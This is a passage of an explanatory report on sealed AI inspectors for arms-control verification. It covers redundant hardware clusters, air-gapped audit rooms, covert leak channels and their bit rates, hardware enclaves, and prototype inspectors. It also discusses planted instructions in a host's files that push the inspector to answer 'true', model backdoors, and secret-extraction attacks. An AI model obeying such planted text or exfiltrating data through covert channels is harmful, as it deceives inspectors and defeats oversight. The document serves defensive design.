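3. The inspecting party takes its own copy apart and compares it with the design. That copy has never touched anything secret, so it can leave the host's site.
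4. The two sides test the chosen copy together and then use it.

Suppose a host has rigged some of ten copies. If it rigged one, the inspecting party has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing that copy for the inspection. If the inspecting party takes only one other copy apart, the host does best to rig five, which gives a 28% chance (5/10 × 5/9) that the copy in use is rigged and the one taken apart is clean. If the inspecting party takes five copies apart, the host's best chance falls to 10%, and a host who rigged a single copy has a 50% chance of exposure. Five copies is a lot to destroy when each is an AI server. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understands its practicalities well.

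In Sandia's latest design, which Brotz, Polack and colleagues describe in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), the host supplies the red hardware and the inspecting party writes the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own black unit. The host knows that its hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspecting party knows which program it wrote. But the inspecting party still has to trust the host's hardware to run that program correctly, and the chip could contain a hidden switch. Brotz and colleagues still describe mutual trust in the measuring system as a major challenge.

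Philippe and colleagues prefer to avoid measuring the secret. In one of their protocols, a host wants to show that 25 weapons are identical to a reference weapon. The host prepares 26 films, each exposed with the negative image of a weapon, and the inspectors decide at random which film goes behind which weapon. Exposing the film to radiation through the weapon adds the positive image, and if the two images match, the film turns a uniform grey. A host with one fake has to make a special negative for it, and the inspectors have only a 1 in 26 chance of putting that film behind the fake. An AI inspector can't avoid the secret in a comparable way, because it must read the host's files to judge them.

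### Why an AI inspector is harder

The punched card holds 64 bytes, and the TRIS software is stored on chips of about 1 MB. The 70-billion-weight Llama model from the running example takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight. CIVET's reviewers could read its program line by line, but hashing Llama's weights confirms only that both sides have the same file.

The old processors are also far too slow. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so reading the host's 100,000 tokens once takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. The Russian processor, at 100 million operations per second, would need more than four years. Even with the 8-billion-weight Llama, it would need six months. The 6502 can address only 64 KB of memory, less than a sixth of the host's 400 KB of text.

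So the parties need modern accelerators with tens of billions of transistors, and taking those apart may not reveal tampering. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves. Because the circuits and layout stayed the same, the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Random selection would fail against this kind of tampering, because the laboratory could examine a rigged chip and still pass it. Cankaya also quotes a review of arms control electronics that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

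### Three clusters, one answer

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. In his design, each state trusts only its own machines, and nothing leaves until all the machines agree:

1. The host, the inspecting party and a third party each provide a small cluster, with different hardware and software from separate supply chains. All the clusters stand in the host's data centre inside one air gap.
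2. Optical splitters copy every input to all of them. A simple splitter is just two glass fibres fused together, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.
3. Each cluster works out the answer independently.
4. The system compares the answers. If they are identical, it releases the answer to both sides at once, through a gateway that removes hidden signals.
5. If any answer differs, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

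If the inspecting party has rigged its cluster to send out the host's code, the other clusters will not produce the same output, so the code stays inside. If the host has rigged its own cluster to report compliance, the inspecting party's cluster will produce a different result. Two clusters would be enough to catch either kind of rigging. With a third, an attacker has to subvert two foreign clusters, and if one cluster's output differs from the others', investigators know where to start looking.

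Aircraft and spacecraft also use redundant computers, mainly to keep working when one fails. Under majority voting, the inspecting party and the third party could together release something that the host's cluster had refused. Cankaya's rule instead gives every party a veto. A host who expects a bad verdict can misuse the veto by making its cluster disagree, and a deliberate disagreement can leak a little information. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate and on a procedure for telling accidents from malice, but he does not specify the procedure.

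The clusters also have to agree when everyone is honest. Computers round after each calculation, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Occasionally the difference changes a word, which may change the rest of the inspector's reasoning. If that changed the verdict on 1% of questions, a session of 40 questions would have a 33% chance of stopping at least once.

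Cankaya reproduces the rounding exactly. The parties record the chip type, weights, software versions, batch size and how the work was divided among chips, so that another machine can imitate the original order of additions. He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using an emulator he has not yet optimised for speed. Verde, an earlier system he cites, got identical results from several different Nvidia GPUs, but exact agreement would be harder between chips from separate supply chains.

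### A small controller and a fast machine

A party cannot fully trust even its own AI accelerators, which are complicated and may come from abroad. Cankaya therefore splits each party's cluster into an *instructor* and an *executor*. The instructor is a small controller that compares bits, manages memory and checks signatures. It is simple enough for engineers to prove its logic correct. The executor is an ordinary fast AI machine that nobody has to trust.

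He developed the split for checking a computation that the host says it has already done. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the host's claimed result, so the executor has to do the computation itself. The instructor then compares the two results. An earlier project, TrustGuard, suggests that such a controller can be small. Its prototype, written in 3,543 lines of hardware code, checks a much larger processor's work before letting anything out.

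The instructor's check protects less when the executor runs the AI inspector, because the host has made no earlier claim to compare the verdict with. The instructor can tell whether "true" is a permitted answer, but not whether it is the right one. Protection then depends on the other clusters, and if all three parties used the same make of accelerator, a single hidden switch could produce the same wrong verdict in all of them. The parties could mix in test repositories whose answers they already know, as nuclear inspectors check their equipment with reference samples. This would catch an executor that is always wrong, but not one that gives a wrong verdict only when a particular phrase appears in the host's files.

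### When the clusters share a flaw

Cankaya says that the comparison protects the parties only if the clusters do not have the same vulnerabilities, and that the clusters should share little code and have different architectures. But products developed separately can still share flaws. GPUs from three makers had the *LeftoverLocals* leak, and all three of the cache connectors that Song and colleagues read left out the salt. Few companies manufacture advanced chips, too. Nvidia and AMD, for example, both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their leading AI accelerators.

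Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of subverting any one foreign cluster. If the flaws are independent, the chance of subverting two is 1%. A 5% chance that both share a flaw the attacker knows raises the total to about 6%, and adding a third foreign cluster only lowers it to about 5%. Once there are a few clusters, making them more different helps more than adding another.

Nobody appears to have tested mixing different processors for AI inspectors. Cankaya's closest precedent, a design called SAFER PATH, relied on physically diverse hardware, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret must subvert every foreign cluster at the same moment, because a single failure causes a disagreement that everyone notices. However, the state can practise on a replica for as long as it likes.

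The AI model is the hardest part to diversify. To produce identical outputs, all three clusters have to run the same weights, so a backdoor trained into the model would be in every cluster. The splitters also deliver the same files to each cluster, so if the host has planted an instruction in its code that gets the inspector to answer "true", all three will give that answer. Cankaya lists both backdoors and planted instructions as unsolved problems.

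The parties could run a different model on each cluster and compare only the one-word verdicts. An instruction that fools one model might not fool another, although models trained on similar text may well share weaknesses. Different models would also disagree more often about honest evidence, and each disagreement would stop the session.

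## Building the air-gapped room

Comparing the clusters' answers protects the host only if nothing can leave by another route. The parties therefore put the clusters behind an *air gap*, meaning that no network cable or radio link connects them to the outside. But the room still needs electricity, cooling, a way in for the host's files and a way out for the verdict, and people must enter to install things. A rigged machine could try to send the files out through any of these.

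### Where the room stands and who guards it

Cankaya would rather have an audit room inside each of the host's data centres than a few shared ones. But a state with dozens of data centres would then need dozens of rooms, and each could leak. If the rooms were shared, the host would have to send its material to them, and Cankaya leaves open what transfer procedure governments would accept. In the running example, the host's 400 KB fits on any memory card, but the host would still have to be sure that nobody copied the card on the way.

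The inspecting party has to work in a building that the host put up. The United States had a similar problem in Moscow, where Soviet workers built the structure of its new embassy. In 1985 American officials found that it was full of listening devices. The United States eventually replaced the top floors using its own materials and workers, and the building opened in 2000. MIRI notes that standard, portable parts are easier to check than a building. The parties could therefore put up a free-standing steel enclosure in an ordinary hall, using panels that both have examined and leaving enough space to walk around it.

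A third country could offer neutral ground, but its government might also want the secret. Some hosts may face this risk anyway, because American companies are building data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* links this trend to limits on capacity at home. Lawfare suggests that American regulators could set standards for access, staff screening and hardware vetting, but points out that they have no jurisdiction overseas. War is a risk too. Analysts say that the United States and Iran have both attacked data centres in the Persian Gulf, according to The Washington Times (2026). For two rival states, the host's own site is probably the best choice, since the host has the most to lose from a leak and can guard against one there.

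Cankaya also wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter and of the cables that the inspecting party has installed. Inspectors would occasionally check other things, including the optical parts, the seals, and whether each device came from the party that claims to have made it. He does not think seals alone can stop a capable state from tampering, so cameras, sensors or guards have to watch the equipment for as long as it is installed. Cameras should face the door and the outside of the enclosure, because a camera pointed at the servers could record data that a rigged machine sends by flickering its status lights.

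In a full-size data centre, inspectors can check only a sample. If they examine 300 devices and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are rigged. A single rigged part in the audit room may be enough to leak the files, but the room may hold as few as three racks, so the parties can check every part.

### One session through the links

Cankaya's room is a permanent installation. The inspecting party can send a challenge at any time, usually the hash of some past network traffic, and the host must produce the matching traffic. The same links would work for the running example, where the inspecting party asks up to 40 questions about the host's files.

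The questions enter through a *data diode*, a link that carries data in one direction only. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. Between them is an optical isolator, which lets light through only towards the receiving end. This stops a rigged machine in the room from replying along the question line. The host also taps the line with glass splitters on both sides of the isolator, so it would see any light travelling backwards.

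These parts contain no logic, so both sides can inspect them. They only need to confirm that each part is a piece of glass, a laser or a sensor and nothing more. If they have to cut a part open to be sure, they can swap in a spare and send the original to a laboratory.

The splitters also give the host a copy of every question, which its own cluster has to read anyway. This is harmless when the challenge is only a hash. In the running example, the host has already committed to its files, so it can't change them to suit the questions, but it could use what it learned to prepare for the next inspection. An inspecting party that uses this room should therefore expect to use each question only once.

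The host sends its files along a second line, and splitters deliver the same light to every cluster. Each cluster recomputes the hashes. If a file is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host fails the challenge.

A cheaper version of the room has just two computers, one for each side, and brings in a neutral party's computer only when the two disagree. But the host's files have to stay in the room until the third computer has read them, which delays the erasure. Some versions would send in a team of people to settle the dispute instead, but its members would remember what they read.

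Once the clusters agree, the answer leaves by optical fibre. A splitter gives the host a copy of the signal from the inspecting party's machine, and the host compares it with its own result. But the light could carry a second message in its exact wavelength, its polarisation or small changes in brightness, so the host places a converter on the line. The converter turns the light into an electrical signal, reads the bits and sends only the bits on with a new laser. The inspecting party has no reason to trust the host's converter, so another splitter sends a copy of its output back to the inspecting party's machine, which checks that the answer is unchanged.

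The converter also has to control when each answer leaves. A rigged machine that could delay each answer by any whole number of seconds up to 1,023 could encode 10 bits in each delay, or 400 bits over 40 answers, which is five times as much as the answers themselves carry. If the converter sends every answer at a fixed time and in a fixed length, the delay carries no information.

This is much harder on a busy data-centre connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a similar gateway for all of a data centre's traffic, which would hold packets briefly and release them in a batch every 10 milliseconds. A host could still hide about 19 bits in the number of packets in each batch, or roughly 1,900 bits per second, and even more in their order, so the gateway would fix both.

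That gateway also has to fill some fields in network messages with random values, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack the connection. If one side chose the values alone, it could hide a message in them. So each side picks a number in secret and gives the other a commitment to it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the host picked 0110 and the inspecting party 1010, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The parties could use the same method to decide which splitter to send to the laboratory.

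The converter can't remove the information in a deliberate disagreement between the clusters. If a rigged machine can force a disagreement at any one of the 40 questions, or not at all, it can send 41 different signals, or a little over 5 bits. The parties can set a low limit on faults, because accidental hardware faults should be rare with so few GPUs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. If each of the three parties brings one server with eight GPUs, an eight-hour session uses 192 GPU-hours and has about a 0.4% chance of a failure. The parties could reasonably treat a second fault in the same session as an attack, provided they have already dealt with the rounding differences between chips.

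### Radio, sound, power and water

Besides the official links, a rigged machine could communicate through the room's walls, floor, power cables or cooling pipes. MIRI collected experiments that show how fast such signals can carry data. Most used purpose-built equipment, but the radio experiment used ordinary memory chips and the power-line experiment needed only software.

| Path | Rate achieved, bits per second | Time to send the host's 400 KB |
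|---|---|---|
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | 17 million | 0.2 seconds |
| Ultrasound through 6 m of air | 180,000 | 18 seconds |
| Radio through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 32 seconds |
| Power cable, by varying a processor's load | 1,000 | 53 minutes |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, at 1.5 m | 40 | 22 hours |

Steel walls block radio well. Engineers measure the weakening in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB means a tenfold drop in power. A memory chip's radio signal loses about 9 dB each time it passes through a certain thickness of steel, and a one-millimetre wall is about 140 times that thickness. In practice the signal escapes through the openings, so MIRI would run every cable, pipe and air duct through a channel with at least two right-angle turns. Each turn also weakens ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB, and ultrasound hardly passes from air into metal.

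Vibration travels well through continuous solid material, so the racks must not touch one another or the walls, and they stand on vibration-absorbing mounts. MIRI suggests placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack. The plate would shatter if somebody tunnelled under the building and drilled upwards.

Cooling water can carry both sound and electrical signals. MIRI proposes letting the water fall through open air into a grounded tank inside the enclosure. The fall breaks the column of water, and the grounding drains away electrical signals. A clear plastic tank would also let everyone see that no cable is hidden in the pipe.

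Power cables are harder to secure. A filter can block high-frequency signals, but it has to pass the 50 or 60 Hz current that runs the machines, and commercial filters usually let through signals of up to several kilohertz. If frequencies up to 10 kHz get through and the signal is as strong as the background noise, one cable can carry 10,000 bits per second, enough to send out the host's files in just over five minutes. MIRI would add electrical noise to the cable, which could cut the rate to tens of bits per second.

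For a small room, the parties could use batteries instead. A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough for the example's 140 GB model and its 33 GB cache, and draws about 10 kW. Three of these servers would use 240 kWh in eight hours, about the capacity of four electric car batteries. Both sides could then disconnect the room from the mains before loading the files. Cankaya lists the power supply as an open question. Each side will suspect electrical equipment supplied by the other. For example, IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government discourage AI data centres from buying Chinese components.

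Noise is also MIRI's main defence against radio signals that get past the steel. The most information a channel can carry is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. A transmitter using a band 1 GHz wide can send at most 1,000 bits per second if its signal is 62 dB weaker than the noise, or about 1.4 million times.

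The defender produces the noise with a jammer, which would normally drown out the defender's own sensors too. MIRI describes two ways to avoid this. The jammer can pause at moments the attacker can't predict so that the sensors can listen. Or it can run continuously while the sensors subtract the noise, since the defender knows exactly what the jammer is sending. An experiment with ordinary radios removed 39 dB of noise by subtraction.

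### Why a few bits matter here

MIRI designed these defences for a whole data centre, where the inspecting party worries that the host will run forbidden work and smuggle out the results. In that setting, MIRI would accept a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years.

In the audit room, the host worries that the inspecting party's machines, which can read the host's files, will leak them. At the same 5,000 bits per second, the machines could send out the 400 KB in 11 minutes. Much smaller leaks could also do harm, since an encryption key is often only 256 bits long. The magnetic signal in the table, which MIRI ignores because it is so slow, could send a key that long in about six seconds. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits can matter in this room, because the inspecting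 party can program its machines to look for whatever it most wants to know.

To hold that 1 GHz radio band to one bit per hour, the signal would have to be 127 dB weaker than the noise, or about five trillion times. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya et al.) concludes that trying to block every bit is probably futile. The two positions are compatible if the host assumes that a few bits may escape and makes sure that a leak that small would be worth little. It could keep passwords and keys out of the files it commits to, and replace any that remain as soon as the session ends.

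In MIRI's data centre, the inspecting party installs radio sensors to catch the host. Around the audit room, the inspecting party could use such a sensor to receive a signal from its own rigged machine. The host should therefore own the sensors and jammers here, and the inspecting party can check that they do not interfere with its cluster.

Governments already have standards for rooms that must not leak information. In the United States, a *SCIF* (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room for the most closely held intelligence, and a directive called ICD 705 covers its construction, including walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. *TEMPEST* is the American codename for protection against stray signals. The problem became public in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed that someone outside a building could pick up radio waves from a computer screen and reconstruct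 the picture. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures designed to meet NSA 94-106, the US National Security Agency's specification for shielded rooms, weakened radio signals by 100 dB.

Cankaya considers such rooms unsuitable for whole data centres, partly because workers assemble and test the power filters by hand in small numbers. That is much less of a problem for a single room with three racks. But builders of these rooms mostly worry about stray signals from ordinary equipment, while the audit room may contain a machine deliberately built to transmit. So a 100 dB enclosure is a good start, but the parties would also need jamming, sensors and an empty, guarded strip around the room.

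Standards for AI data centres are less advanced. The US standards agency NIST published a first draft of its threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites that train frontier models as a separate class because so much value is concentrated there, and describes both foreign states and insiders as likely attackers.

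### RAND's secure data centres

The closest existing plan for a whole building is in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026). It describes purpose-built data centres that run trained AI models and protect them from theft, manipulation and misuse by the most advanced states. RAND calls this degree of protection Security Level 5, the highest on its scale.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes. Engineers would *formally verify* the rules for passing data between the parts, meaning they would prove mathematically that the rules meet the specification. RAND follows the design from the first concept down to the circuits and leaves out every feature the job doesn't need. Such a centre has few connections, fixed software and tightly limited physical access, so RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response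 and pilot projects. RAND believes one could be built today with proven technologies, and it urges governments and companies to start on detailed designs and prototypes.

Much of this would suit an audit room, where the inspector's software is already fixed in advance and both sides can inspect a diode. But the owner in RAND's scenario is defending its own equipment against outsiders, whereas in an audit room each side suspects the other's equipment. Formal proofs would help each party trust the small controller it builds for its own cluster, but they would do little to reassure its rival, because they cover the design and not the installed chip.

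Turning a goal such as "nothing leaks" into a list of safeguards is hard even without a rival present. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) applied STPA, a safety engineering method, to an AI data centre under attack by a state. They concluded that accurate results required experts in the field, and that a team departing from the standard procedure needed a facilitator. An audit room would need such experts from both sides, working in front of each other.

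### People going in and out

Nobody has to be in the room while the inspector works. People enter to install the machines, to repair them and to erase them at the end. If something breaks during a session, the parties should erase the machines before anyone opens the door, even though this means starting the session again.

The host cares most about what the inspecting party's staff carry out, since a memory card could hold all its files. The inspecting party cares most about what the host's staff carry in, such as a replacement part that changes the verdict. Each side should therefore search the other's people on the way in and on the way out, and phones and watches should stay outside. Nobody should be in the room without someone from the other side present. Nuclear forces have long had a similar rule, which requires two authorised people to be present around a weapon so that each can notice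 if the other does something wrong.

American patent courts have run small inspections of this kind for years. When one company accuses another of copying an invention in its software, the accuser's experts may need to read the source code. The model order of the federal court for Northern California requires the code to be kept on a secured computer in a locked room, with no internet or network connection. Experts may not copy code to any device, but they can ask for limited parts on paper. The owner can watch them, and the inspecting side must keep a list of everyone who has seen the code. Because people can't forget what they read, an optional rule bars anyone who has seen the other side's secrets from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

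Governments have used review rooms to look for hidden weaknesses. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where its employees with British security clearance examined the code of its telecoms equipment. The centre's oversight board, chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in 2018 that it could not be sure the code in the room was the code running in British networks, because the centre had trouble turning the source code into exactly the program Huawei had shipped. A sealed inspection could fail in the same way. The hashes show which files the inspector read, but the parties also need to show that the host built its working system from those files.

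In another case, Reuters reported in October 2017 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian company, Echelon, examine the source code of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. HPE wanted approval to sell the product to Russian government bodies. It said that the review took place at its own site outside Russia, under close supervision, and that no code left. But Echelon was working for a Russian defence agency and had to report any weaknesses it found to the government. Former American intelligence officials told Reuters that the review could help Russia find ways to stop the software from detecting attacks, though nobody has publicly linked an attack to the review. An AI inspector limited to four permitted answers could have reported far less.

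Air-gapped language models are already in use for secret work. In *Securing Intelligence*, a 2026 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos argue for them because models reached over the internet raise concerns about security, privacy and control of data. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months setting up OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. Microsoft kept the model's weights fixed so it could read secret files without learning from them and later revealing them to someone else. A sealed inspector would also have fixed weights, but its users are not cleared to see the files, so it can't be allowed to answer in free text as Microsoft's model does.

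The worst known failures on isolated military networks came through removable media. In 2008 an infected flash drive, plugged into a laptop at an American base in the Middle East, spread malicious software to classified networks. The Pentagon banned flash drives that November. Little more than a year later, Chelsea Manning, an intelligence analyst with permission to work in a secure facility in Iraq and read its secret records, copied hundreds of thousands of them to a rewritable CD marked as Lady Gaga songs and carried it out.

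The audit room can be stricter because nobody needs to work in it. The host's files arrive by fibre, so the parties can remove or seal the servers' CD drives and USB ports before the first session. Any spare part or tool that is in the room after the files arrive should stay there until the parties erase or destroy it.

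## Running the inspector inside a hardware enclave

An air-gapped room protects the host's files by controlling everything around the machines, while an enclave relies on the processor to protect them. The server can stand in an ordinary data centre and belong to anyone, because the processor is meant to stop even its owner from seeing inside the enclave. The parties save the cost of a steel enclosure and two sets of guards, but they have to trust the company that designed the chip.

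### From start-up to the first question

Intel's first enclave technology, SGX, protects a single program. Newer designs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole *virtual machine*, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A session begins in much the same way on all of them:

1. The processor loads the inspector's software and hashes it. The resulting hash is the *measurement*.
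2. From then on, the processor encrypts whatever the software writes to main memory. The key never leaves the chip, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
3. The inspector creates a new pair of keys in this protected memory. It sends out the public key and keeps the private one.
4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurement, the inspector's public key and a random number from the party that asked for it. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old attestation.
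5. Each party checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker. It also compiles the published source code and checks that it gets the same measurement.
6. The host encrypts its files so that only the holder of the inspector's private key can open them, and sends them.

Step 5 fails if the parties can't reproduce the program exactly, a problem the British reviewers had with Huawei's code. The measurement also covers only what the processor loaded at the start. In the running example, the software would normally load the 140 GB model later, so it has to hash the weights itself. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that does this and signs a separate statement of which model it ran. Hashing took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so the 70-billion-weight model would probably need less than ten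 minutes.

A model of this size also needs a GPU, which must be protected too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, produces its own attestation, and releases the session keys only after the attestations are verified. The main processor and the GPU then encrypt what they send each other. If several GPUs share the work, they also encrypt the traffic between them.

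According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, a user must still trust that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, issues genuine certificates, and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. The user doesn't have to trust the data centre's operating system, network or storage. However, the primer says that someone with physical access to the running machine and specialised equipment can break the protection.

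### What current hardware can run

Until recently, an enclave could cover only one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, still calls this the central limitation. By June, Asad and Grunseid had measured eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs connected by encrypted links in one server. They didn't measure work spread over several servers, but a sealed inspection shouldn't need that. The example's model and attention cache together take up about 173 GB, which would just fit in the 183 GB of usable memory on one B200.

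Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same server with the protection on and off:

| Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Four GPUs running a 229-billion-weight model, tuned | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs running the same model, tuned | about 3% |
| Untuned software, or long inputs with short answers | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the encrypted channel through which the main processor sends commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, a program that sent 181 separate commands per step ran 2.4 times slower, but bundling them into one reduced the loss to 4%.

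If several GPUs share the model, an inspector that reads 100,000 tokens and writes little is close to the "long inputs with short answers" row, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading. Using one GPU avoids this exchange. The slowdown matters little for inspection, since even at 40% lower speed, the longest audit in Rowstron's tests would have taken less than two and a half hours instead of 85 minutes.

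Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, though they say Nvidia reports similar results. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) warns against assuming a fixed figure, because the loss depends on the model.

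These benchmarks measure speed and don't test security. Asad and Grunseid write that the protection covers data in GPU memory, but the encrypted paths they list all run to the GPU or between GPUs. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 could not keep the contents of GPU memory confidential the way processors protect main memory. The 33 GB attention cache would be stored in GPU memory. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, which makes them harder to tap than the plug-in modules of main memory.

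Asad and Grunseid also had to restart the machine between tests, because earlier programs could leave a GPU in an abnormal state. One early run showed a 16% loss of speed instead of the true 2%. They report no leftover data, only a difference in speed, but the GPU evidently did not return to a clean state when a program ended.

### Requirements for the model

An enclave can protect any program. Shumailov and colleagues asked what else is necessary when the program is a language model that several parties have to trust. They start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two could agree on a model, a prompt, a rule that each input is a 32-bit whole number, and two permitted outputs, "first" and "second". They would then need three things from the system that runs the model:

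- It keeps no state. The model must not learn or retain anything from what it reads, so that nothing can leak later and nobody gets different treatment because of an earlier session.
- It controls the flow of information. The parties fix what goes in and out, and they can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- The model is trustworthy and can do the task well enough.

In the running example, the software can make the weights read-only, which stops the model from learning. The software still has to clear the cache and the inspector's written reasoning. Rowstron's inspector starts fresh on each question and has no long-term memory, so an instruction planted in one session cannot affect the next.

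Shumailov and colleagues also imagine an ideal machine, a chip with an open model built into its circuits. The parties could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They would put it in a metal cage, give it only memory that the hardware erases, and switch it off and on to reset it. No such chip exists, and Shumailov and colleagues expect parties to use enclaves in the meantime.

They admit that this gives weaker assurance than cryptography, which comes with proofs. Nobody can prove that a model will understand a question as its author meant it. But cryptographic methods are far too slow for this work. Duddu and He cite a system in which two or more parties jointly run a 7-billion-weight Llama model without revealing their inputs. It needs about five minutes per token, so 500 tokens of reasoning would take more than 40 hours.

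### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron's prototype is closest to the running example. The host begins a session by signing a *ticket* that contains a random number, the time, and the limits on questions and file requests. The host then starts the inspector, whose attestation includes the ticket, so the inspecting party can see which limits apply. The inspecting party checks the attestation before asking anything.

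For each answer, the inspector sends the host its verdict and the running hash of their exchange. The host signs these to confirm that it showed the inspector that evidence. The inspector adds its own signature and sends the result to the inspecting party. The host therefore sees every verdict first and can hold back an unfavorable one by refusing to sign, although a refusal would look suspicious.

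For the test on 21 papers, Rowstron emulated the enclave and its attestation on a desktop processor that doesn't support enclaves. The inspector sent its requests over the internet to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The results therefore reflect the model's judgement and don't show how well a real enclave would have protected the code.

A second AI agent, working for the inspecting party, broke five broad questions into true-or-false ones. Two of the five were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from the code. With the right papers, 37 of the 42 answers were yes. Rowstron looked into the five no answers and thought they were correct. One repository seems to have contained only empty outlines of source files. When he gave this second agent a randomly chosen wrong paper for each repository, all 42 answers were no.

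The remaining questions asked whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The wrong paper should hardly have affected these answers, because the code was the same, yet 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron says less than 20%, which is right only if the other 42 answers are included. He thinks the changed answers were borderline cases. But a treaty question such as "Did the host test this model adequately?" also calls for judgement, and an answer that may change on a second run is weak grounds for accusing a state of cheating. The parties would do better to ask narrow factual questions, such as whether a log exists for a named test.

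Rowstron used Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI, to check the statements instead of checking every one by hand, and gave it full access to the code and the papers. Its assessments matched every answer to the first two questions and differed from 11 of the other 63, though in three of these cases only the reasons differed. But the tool used the same Gemini model as the inspector, so the two may have made the same mistakes.

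Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 true-or-false questions. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 questions, so the limit in the running example would have cut them short. An early draft of Rowstron's paper described question limits that he had not yet programmed, and the inspector reported that they were missing from the code.

Rowstron tested only the remote commercial model, not the weaker one that would keep the host's code inside the enclave. In the prototype, the host chooses the remote model's provider and supplies the account, so a company can rely on a confidentiality contract it already has with the provider. That would not help a state if the provider is based in a rival state.

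Enclaves on GPUs may make this choice less stark, since the 70-billion-weight Llama could run on one B200. The owners of the best commercial models keep the weights secret, though, so the parties could confirm from a hash that the agreed file had run but could not examine the model beforehand.

### A prototype with signed plans

Rowstron says little about how two parties agree on an inspector's exact instructions. Another prototype, released as open-source software in 2026, focuses on this. The two sides write a *plan* that specifies the input data, the open model and its instructions, the short programs that process the results, and the output. Both sign it, and the enclave runs only that plan.

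In one example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of the conversations is about work. The software checks that the company's question fits the signed rules, then releases only the totals. The software runs on a commercial enclave service, and each time users connect, they can compare the measurement of the running software with the published code.

A dishonest host could test planted instructions on its own copy of the open model, so the developers suggest picking one of several approved models at random when the session starts. An instruction would then have to work on all of them. Each side could also add a filter hidden from the other. The filter could only read the files and return a tiny amount of information, so it couldn't leak the files.

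The developers don't claim that their demonstration is secure. Anyone can log in as either party and see both sides' data, a restart may lose the plans and the data, and nobody with a reason to break the system has tried to. Attestation would pass despite the login flaw, because the flaw is in the software that the developers published, and the enclave is running exactly that software.

### Trusted Model Environment

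The Trusted Model Environment, which Duddu and He built in 2026, answers in free text, so it can't block everything except four permitted words. Duddu and He trained the main model further to resist questions designed to extract secrets. A second model, the *monitor*, reads each answer before release, and if it finds a secret, a *paraphraser* rewrites the answer. All of this runs on one H100 GPU in confidential mode, so they used models with only 7 to 9 billion weights.

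In one test, a party held a document with names, places and dates it had to protect, and others asked questions about it. The attacker knew which items were secret and tailored the questions to extract them.

| Share of answers that revealed a secret | Enclave only | With the extra training, monitor and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks designed to extract the secrets | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Questions asking for hints or spellings | 49–66% | 2–5% |

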